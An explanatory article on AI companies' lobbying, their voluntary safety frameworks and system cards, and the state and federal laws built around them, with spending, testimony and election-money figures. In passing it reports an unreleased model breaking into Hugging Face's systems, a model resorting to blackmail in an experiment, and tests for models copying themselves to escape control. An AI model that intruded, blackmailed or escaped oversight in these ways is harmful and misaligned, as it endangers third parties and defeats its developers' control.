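# AI industry lobbying and the role of voluntary safety disclosures in legislation

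## Safety frameworks, voluntary commitments and the laws in dispute

AI industry lobbying is the attempt by AI companies to shape the laws that govern them. The main participants are frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Laws usually define frontier developers by the computing power used to train a model, and sometimes also by revenue.

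Since 2023, AI companies have published documents about how they test for and limit severe risks, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. They began before any law required it. Legislators have since had to decide whether to require the documents, have outsiders check them, replace them with stricter rules, or treat them as a reason to hold off on legislating. The companies lobby on that decision, and several have changed their position since 2023.

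Most of the argument concerns two kinds of document. A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which a developer states which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger safeguards, and who decides. A *system card* is a report the developer publishes with a particular model, describing its test results and safeguards. Outsiders can compare the card with the framework to check whether the company kept its promises, but only as far as the company's own account allows.

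### What a framework contains

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. The current text, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. Its central table lists, for each of four dangers, a capability that would call for stronger precautions, the company's own plan, and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

For chemical and biological weapons, the threshold is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. The matching safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users whom the company exempts from the screening, payments to outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and security controls.

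Anthropic sets no score on a named test above which safeguards become compulsory. It writes that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff run tests, collect other evidence and argue in writing that the risk is low enough. The company dropped prespecified evaluations in October 2024, saying that fixed tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early. That is a fair reason, but the change leaves outsiders with less to check. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded that ruling out whether a model had crossed an earlier threshold for automated research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

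The present threshold for automated research is the closest to being numerical. It addresses the worry that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that every other danger arrives before anyone has prepared for it. Anthropic will count the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the pace they would have kept without significant help from AI. The second condition applies only if automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend looks set to accelerate further. Doubling the pace is a demanding standard because yearly gains multiply. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

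In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company attributed the decision to its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than to anything it had observed in current ones. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but said the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgement concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

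METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already examined the same question with access to unpublished data behind Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the wider assessments that the company now issues every three to six months. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not. The wording of such a threshold can leave room for doubt about whether a model has crossed it, even among people who have seen the unpublished data.

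Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, submit its risk reports to at least one disinterested outside reviewer, and log all critical AI-development activity and have AI systems search the logs for threats. It commits to delaying a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has a clear lead over every competitor, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. If all the relevant competitors can already make that argument, it will wait until it can too. It may still choose to pause in other cases.

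Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic needs their approval only when it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

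The same two officers propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic needs no outside consent, but it must publish the new text, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect. There have been nine versions so far, five of them in 2026. Most of the edits were small, but version 3, in February 2026, was a large rewrite. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 separates what the company expects to do alone from recommendations for the industry that it "cannot commit to following" by itself. It also adds a public roadmap of safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

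Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful developers will set the pace of AI development. The argument has some merit, but it is also a reason to legislate, since a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment just when competition makes it hard to keep.

### The voluntary document and the legal one

OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework*, has simpler levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new ones. Under the framework, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI first used the Critical level on 1 September 2026. It announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws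 in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, advises on safeguards. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the resulting decisions.

OpenAI's safety framework is changing too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company announced a rewrite in August, after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models.

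OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its official framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Union's code of practice. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it sorts models into three tiers for dangers such as cyberattack and loss of human control. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. The Preparedness Framework remains in use alongside it, in part for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

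Anthropic divides its promises in the same way. In a footnote to its policy, it assigns the requirements of statutes such as California's to "separate compliance frameworks". California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its statute, so a company can put its more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, where breaking them carries less legal risk.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of having done this first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, relays his claim that the company's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment (use of a model by the company's own staff). Calvin is a critic, and his summary alone does not prove the claim. OpenAI's legal document does cover internal use in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

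### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Safety frameworks and system cards spread partly because governments asked companies for promises before passing laws. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

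The companies promised to have internal and external testers attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to copy a model. They would also reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and publish each major model's abilities and limits. Finally, they promised to research AI's social risks and use AI on problems such as disease and climate change. Most of the July text applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

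The Seoul commitments were narrower, and they were firmer on severe risk. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a summit co-hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The American signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China). More companies joined later.

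Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold. They could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

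No agency was responsible for checking compliance with either set of commitments, and neither text set a penalty for companies that broke their promises. Consumer-protection and securities law can punish a firm for deceiving the public about its practices, but that was true before the companies signed. The signatories kept their promises unevenly.

### The laws and bills

A binding obligation can be enforced through a penalty, a court order or legal liability, unlike voluntary frameworks and commitments. Most of the dispute over whether frontier developers should have such obligations, and how demanding they should be, is about seven measures.

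| Date | Measure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | California SB 1047 | Safety bill for developers of the largest models; Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September |
| August 2024 | EU AI Act | European regulation in force; its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with those duties |
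| September 2025 | California SB 53 | State law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks; in force since January 2026 |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | State law on frontier developers' safety practices; takes effect in January 2027 |
| 2025–26 session | Illinois SB 315 | State measure on frontier developers' safety duties |
| 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | Proposed national law for frontier developers |

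*Preemption* is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can bar states from regulating something at all, as it did in 1978 with airline fares and routes. It can also set a minimum standard that overrides weaker state laws but leaves more protective ones in force, as it does with the minimum wage. This second pattern is called floor preemption. A federal AI law could follow either pattern, so a legislator learns little from a company's support for "federal regulation" until the company specifies which. When a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in 2026, thezvi described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act and doubted that it was better than passing nothing, because of how much state law it would have preempted.

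A *safe harbour* is a rule that treats a company as compliant, or shields it from liability, if it meets a stated condition. Under American copyright law, for example, a website that hosts users' files can avoid damages for their infringements if it removes the material when the copyright owner complains. An AI law could make publishing a safety framework the condition. The framework, which began as a way for outsiders to scrutinise the company, would then also serve as its defence in court. The public benefit would depend on how demanding the law required the framework to be.

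*Regulatory capture* occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry's interests rather than the public's. Some critics accuse frontier AI developers of lobbying for rules too weak to change anything, while others accuse them of lobbying for rules so strict that small competitors cannot afford to comply. Lobbying alone does not prove either charge, because a company may want a law that also serves the public. Both charges should be judged by the law's effects.

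Companies often present voluntary action and legislation as parts of one programme. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for AI legislation in November 2026, then listed voluntary actions the company had taken towards them. Such actions could lead to good law if legislators see that a practice is workable and require it of everyone. But legislators could also conclude from the same disclosures that binding obligations are not urgent, or pass a law that requires only what the companies already do.

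## How AI companies lobby: spending, testimony and elections

Companies try to influence which of these conclusions legislators draw. They pay lobbyists to meet officials and send executives to testify, and they or their executives spend money on elections. Public records document the spending fairly well but provide little evidence of its effects.

### Federal lobbying

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires organisations that lobby the federal government to report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised, who did the lobbying, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. The totals below are in millions of dollars.

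| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 (wider count) | usually over 3 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | at least 2 | 3.0 (wider count) | at least 2 |
| Nvidia | about 0.6 | 0.64 | 4.95 | 2 or less | 1.25 | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 0.26 | 1.7 | 2.99 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.53 |
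| Anthropic | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | 2.11 |

All of these totals come from federal filings, but different sources added them up. Most of the totals for 2023 and 2024 are from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). The 2025 totals for Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI are from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* by Issue One, an advocacy group that campaigns against money in politics, and those for Google and Microsoft are from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nvidia's 2023 figure, about $600,000, is Issue One's running total for the company minus the later years. Anthropic's 2023 figure is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, and its 2025 figure is from Quartz (2026).

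The first-quarter figures for 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and the second-quarter figures come from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Meta's third-quarter figure comes from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The approximate entries for 2026 come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026), which repeats reporting from The Verge.

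Google's apparent jump in lobbying spending in the spring of 2026 is probably an artefact of different counting methods, since Issue One counts more broadly than Axios. Issue One puts 2025 spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, at $16.6 million, while *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* puts it at $13.1 million.

Meta still spends far more on lobbying than other AI companies. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent slightly more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But Meta was already lobbying on a large scale before Congress began discussing frontier models, and the newer companies' spending has grown much faster. Anthropic spent about $5.6 million in the first nine months of 2026, up from $3.1 million in all of 2025.

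Two published totals for AI companies' lobbying in the latest quarter differ. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the reporting arm of a government watchdog, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives a total of $5.79 million, based on the three companies' own reports. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the one in the lobbying law. That makes the companies hard to compare, but it doesn't explain why adding up the same three reports would produce different totals. Double counting might explain it, because a company's total already includes what it pays outside lobbying firms, and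 those firms file their own reports. Spending rose by either count, and the companies' own figures show a 31% increase in one quarter, from $4.42 million to $5.79 million.

Only part of this spending concerns safety disclosures. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, ways of overseeing AI safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Antitrust protection matters for voluntary commitments because competitors that agree on safety measures could be accused of collusion. OpenAI also lobbied on copyright. Anthropic lobbied on AI provisions in the Kids Online Safety Act, chip export controls, and a bill that would make data-centre developers pay for the electricity they use. Nvidia lobbied on export controls, 6G networks and quantum computing.

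Other events also pushed spending up. Anthropic spent the first quarter of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon over what the military could do with its models, and Axios connects the company's lobbying in Congress to that dispute. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that by July the industry's main concerns included federal rules on releasing new models. In June, the government had halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the newspaper that the companies were trying to deter regulation and were equally asking for an industrial policy that supports them. The totals in the table therefore cover more than efforts to defeat or pass safety laws.

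Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Across all employers, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 people lobbied the federal government on AI in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2020. The count includes anyone who lobbied on AI even once that year, so it is a better measure of how many lobbyists worked on AI than of how much work they did on it.

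### What the filings leave out

The biggest omission is the company's position. A lobbyist has to name the subject or bill, but doesn't have to say whether the client wanted it passed, amended or defeated. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) makes this point about the latest reports. Anthropic and Nvidia, for example, both listed export controls in the third quarter. Anthropic has argued for years that the United States should restrict chip sales to China more tightly, while Nvidia has argued for selling more chips there. A total for "AI lobbying" that combines their spending therefore includes some money spent on opposite sides of the same issue.

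POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. That makes it hard to accept a claim it quotes from Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". He could more plausibly argue that companies have far more money to spend than the groups that want stricter rules than the companies do.

The reported amounts are approximate. ProPublica, which tracks the filings in a database, explains that lobbyists round to the nearest $10,000 and need not report very small sums, and that some organisations include money spent lobbying state governments, which doesn't belong in a federal report. Most state lobbying appears only in the records each state keeps under its own rules. This is a serious gap because the main American laws on safety frameworks are state laws. In *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big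 Firms and Upstarts*, one lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that clients were working at the federal level while "playing Whac-a-Mole at the state level". Companies also write to governors and legislators about particular bills, as OpenAI did about SB 1047 in 2024. These letters show a company's position more clearly than filings do, but usually only the important ones become public.

Trade groups report their lobbying separately from their member companies. TechNet spent $440,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000, but these totals do not show what each member company wanted. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reported that the forum did not plan to lobby. Companies also do not have to report most of what they spend on advertising,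 sponsored research, conferences and public relations, even when they are trying to change a legislator's mind.

Finally, personal access costs very little. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his working time lobbying does not have to register as a lobbyist. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying the Trump administration over chip sales to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia reported spending $4.95 million on lobbying that year, less than a fifth of Meta's total. Huang's relationship with the president may have mattered more than that spending, but the filings don't show whether it did.

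### Testimony

Congressional testimony fills one of these gaps, because witnesses must state their views publicly and senators can quote them back later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has taken two quite different positions on what the government should do before a company releases a powerful model.

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI development above some threshold of capability. The agency could withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. He suggested that models should have to pass tests before release, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Independent experts, he said, should audit the results. He wanted to exempt smaller companies and open-source projects below the threshold.

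On 8 May 2025 Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race with China, called by the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz. This time Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He still accepted that some regulation was good, but he had become more worried that it would go too far, and he wanted the industry to work out standards before the government adopted any.

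By 2025 Altman was opposing the central part of his earlier proposal, since an agency that can refuse a licence has a power of prior approval. He may have changed his mind on the merits. He was also talking to a different committee under a different president, and OpenAI had much more to lose from a delayed release. Even in 2023, OpenAI's public advice did not fully match its private advice. The year before, it had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

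At the first of these hearings Altman relied heavily on OpenAI's own safety work. In his written testimony he said the company had spent more than six months testing its GPT-4 model before releasing it, with outside experts trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. OpenAI had published the results in a system card. Citing this work reassured senators that the company was behaving responsibly and gave them a concrete practice they could require of others.

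Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used test results to give the same subcommittee a more alarming account on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced its voluntary commitments. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei said that the models then available could supply some of the missing steps, incompletely and unreliably, and that a straightforward extrapolation suggested models might supply all of them within two or three years. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain for AI hardware and models, set up a testing and auditing regime for powerful new models, and fund research on measuring what models can do.

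In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee on competition with China about an experiment in which one of the company's models resorted to blackmail, and argued that safety had to keep pace with speed. That December Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, testified to House subcommittees about a Chinese hacking campaign that had used the company's Claude model. His testimony relied largely on Anthropic's own investigation.

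Committees have good reason to want evidence from companies' own research and tests, since often nobody else has it. But this puts a company in the awkward position of supplying evidence on laws it is also lobbying over. Anthropic published only a summary of its biological research, because the details could themselves be dangerous, so senators had to take much of Amodei's warning on trust. They also could not know which other results a company had left out. Nor did the test results show which law was needed. Altman cited OpenAI's tests when he was asking for licences, but by 2025 he was asking for industry standards instead, while Anthropic's witnesses kept using their company's tests to argue for outside scrutiny.

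Executives can often avoid testifying. Issue One reports that the White House intervened to spare Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet from a Senate hearing on child safety planned for July 2026. Hearings in the autumn covered chips as well as models. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was due to appear before House and Senate panels in early December, including the Senate Banking Committee on the 3rd, as Congress debated tighter export controls. Beforehand, Nvidia announced new compliance measures, including a requirement that some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill then under discussion, would make location checks mandatory. Lau and colleagues don't say whether the announcement weakened support for the bill. As with voluntary safety frameworks, Congress can either write the practice into law or rely on companies to continue it voluntarily.

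### Election money

Much more AI money now goes to super PACs than to lobbying. These political committees can raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. American companies cannot give directly to candidates for federal office, but they and their executives can give to super PACs. An executive's personal gift is not a decision by the company, so the two sources should be counted separately.

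The largest of the AI committees is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. Its main donors are Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave their own money rather than OpenAI's. Other early backers included the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The committee supports a single national standard for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws. It can support Democrats and Republicans through separate affiliates.

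Public First Action is its main opponent. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, lead the organisation. It supports candidates who favour AI safeguards and also works through affiliated super PACs for each party. Anthropic gave it $20 million of company money in February 2026, about twice what Anthropic reported spending on federal lobbying from 2023 to September 2026. Public First Action is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, but Anthropic announced the gift.

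Meta funds its own political committees and has concentrated on the states, which makes sense if it expects states to write the rules. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for state races elsewhere. It later added one for Republicans and one for Democrats. By February 2026 the company was preparing to spend about $65 million on state elections, roughly two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

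Some of the most prominent gifts did not go through these committees. The Brockmans gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Donald Trump, again from their own money. Altman personally gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Meta and Google each gave the same amount. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, but he also owns businesses in rockets, cars and social media, so it is hard to say how much of that spending was about AI.

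The clearest test of the groups' strength was a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a candidate and New York State Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Its advertisements mostly attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than discussing AI, although Lonsdale, one of the committee's backers, had co-founded Palantir. Public First's Democratic affiliate paid for advertisements supporting Bores.

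For voters who had seen only those attacks, the issue was immigration, and Bores also had well-known rivals with their own supporters, so the result is weak evidence of what people in Manhattan think of safety frameworks. The money was probably meant partly to deter legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills, by showing them that they could face millions of dollars in hostile advertising. Such a campaign can succeed even if its target wins, but election results wouldn't show this because the effect would be bills that nobody introduced.

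Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterms of 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the margins at 259 to 173 or more in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, their first majority of governorships since 2011. Both AI networks had backed candidates from both parties, so the change in control is not a victory for either network.

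In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. But the question combined two issues, and a voter angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may have no view on how OpenAI tests for biological risks. The election's effect on disclosure is clearer in Congress, where Democrats have indicated that they will investigate, among other things, how AI companies report safety incidents. Nvidia began looking for Democratic lobbyists within weeks of the election.

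### What experts say about industry influence

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence less visible than spending and testimony for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They asked what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy, which companies were influencing the process, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

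The researchers then counted how many of the 17 interviews touched on each channel of influence. Agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers think about, came up in 15, and advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, came up in 13. Academic capture, where industry funding affects which research gets done and what it concludes, came up in 10, and information management, where a company controls what regulators get to know, came up in nine. Influence over the media and officials' tendency to defer to people with high status each came up in seven.

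Only one of the six channels on the list corresponds closely to what companies report under the lobbying law, so the spending table shows only part of how they influence policy. Information management is the channel most directly relevant to safety frameworks and system cards. A company that writes the main public account of its own risks has some control over what legislators know about them, even if every statement in the account is true. Agenda-setting is also relevant, because a framework that covers biological weapons and cyberattacks may lead a legislature to regulate those and neglect, say, discrimination or lost jobs.

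But the numbers measure how often experts raised a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. Seventeen interviews can identify possible channels but are too few to estimate how common or effective each one is, particularly since the researchers chose the interviewees for their expertise rather than at random. Experts may have raised some channels more often only because they are easier to observe. The interviews also predate the super PACs of 2025 and 2026, so the absence of election money from the list doesn't mean it is unimportant.

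More seriously, an interview has no comparison case. Suppose a company lobbies against a strict bill and the legislature passes a weak one. An expert may sincerely believe the lobbying caused this, but the legislature might have preferred the weak bill anyway, and the company might have hired more lobbyists because it was afraid of losing. To estimate the effect of the lobbying, a researcher would need some idea of what would have happened without it.

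Political scientists have come closer to this by studying written comments on draft regulations. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. They compared what commenters asked for with how the agencies changed their drafts, and found that business commenters influenced the final rules while others did not. Even this method cannot rule out that an agency had its own reasons for agreeing with business. But it uses two versions of the same text and a dated record of who asked for what, and similar material exists for several of the AI bills.

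## The case for turning published frameworks into law

Some supporters of binding obligations think the companies' own documents are the best place to start. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, presented SB 53 as a way to turn promises that leading developers had already made into duties for all of them. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025 the group supported more transparency, with outsiders checking what companies disclose, but it endorsed no bill. Anthropic has argued for a similar approach since 2025, and some researchers have reached much the same position by comparing styles of regulation.

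### From practice to standard to law

The argument starts from the fact that developers know the most about their models. A legislature that wrote detailed rules in 2023 would have had to guess which tests and safeguards worked. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls that Anthropic expected AI to become capable of producing biological weapons or of dangerous misbehaviour, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He thought a law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers.

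Published frameworks help lawmakers judge which safety requirements are feasible. If several competitors already test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, none of them can easily claim that such testing is impossible or ruinous. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a disclosure law and cited the company's own policy and similar ones at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, which had all kept releasing frontier models. This is good evidence that companies can afford the practices, but weaker evidence that the practices are adequate, because each company chose safeguards it was willing to accept.

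A law can then require every large developer to publish a framework and follow it. That would cover companies that have promised nothing and keep the others from ending their disclosures. Anthropic wrote that under such a law the disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". Its own retreat in February 2026 shows why this matters, although a law that required only disclosure would have let a company weaken its policy as long as it published the change. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei's November essay gives another reason to legislate. Amodei wrote that a single defecting company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved safely, so nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution".

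Such a law is easier to enforce if it punishes false statements. An official may be unable to judge whether a company designed a test well, but can still find out whether the company ran the test it claims to have run, because its employees will usually know. Anthropic's proposal would make it illegal for a developer to lie about following its framework. Employees who reported the lie would then be reporting a breach of law and could rely on existing whistleblower protections.

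The disclosures build up evidence that legislators can use to write stricter and better-targeted rules. In its response to a draft of the California group's report, Anthropic called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base". The group was less willing to rely on what companies choose to reveal. It discussed the tobacco industry, which hid its own research on the harms of smoking, and recommended outside assessments, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system alongside public disclosure.

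### Principles first, rules later

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues make the argument more generally in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). A rule specifies what a company must do, such as running a named test on every new model. A principle specifies the result, such as keeping risk to an acceptable level, and leaves the method to the company. British financial regulation uses both, and one of its principles requires a firm to conduct its business with "due skill, care and diligence".

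Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they cost more to enforce because the regulator has to judge each company's methods. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles for frontier AI and probably moving towards rules over time. They assume that the risks are changing and poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. Anthropic similarly warned in 2025 that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months.

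However, Schuett and colleagues also want regulators to supervise developers closely from the start and governments to build the necessary expertise urgently. A law that only makes companies publish frameworks and follow them leaves out that supervision. It also lets each company set its own goal, so a developer could comply fully by publishing a weak framework and following it. The 2008 financial crisis showed Britain how much supervision matters. Hector Sants, the head of its financial regulator, conceded afterwards that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles.

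A practice can also get worse once a law requires it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, praises the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish voluntarily and supports making such reports mandatory. But he doubts that anyone could define a required report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and he thinks the more careful companies could game it too. If he is right, legislators cannot assume that informative voluntary reports will stay informative once companies' lawyers write them to satisfy a statute.

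### How Anthropic's requests grew

Anthropic published its disclosure proposal in July 2025 and a much more demanding one, the *Advanced AI Framework*, in June 2026.

| | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The largest developers; the company floated cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI R&D |
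| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; AI systems acting against their developers' intentions | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that could worsen the other three |
| Public documents | Safety framework and system cards | The same, plus a risk report at least every six months |
| Checks | The company certifies its own compliance | The company certifies its compliance to an agency each year, and an independent evaluator reviews its risk reports |
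| Power over releases | None | Several options for blocking or deterring dangerous ones |

Between the two proposals, Anthropic supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois. It had wanted a federal law, but it endorsed California's SB 53. In December 2025 it said it had done so because developers should be open about how they manage catastrophic risks, and because the law left them flexibility and spared smaller companies.

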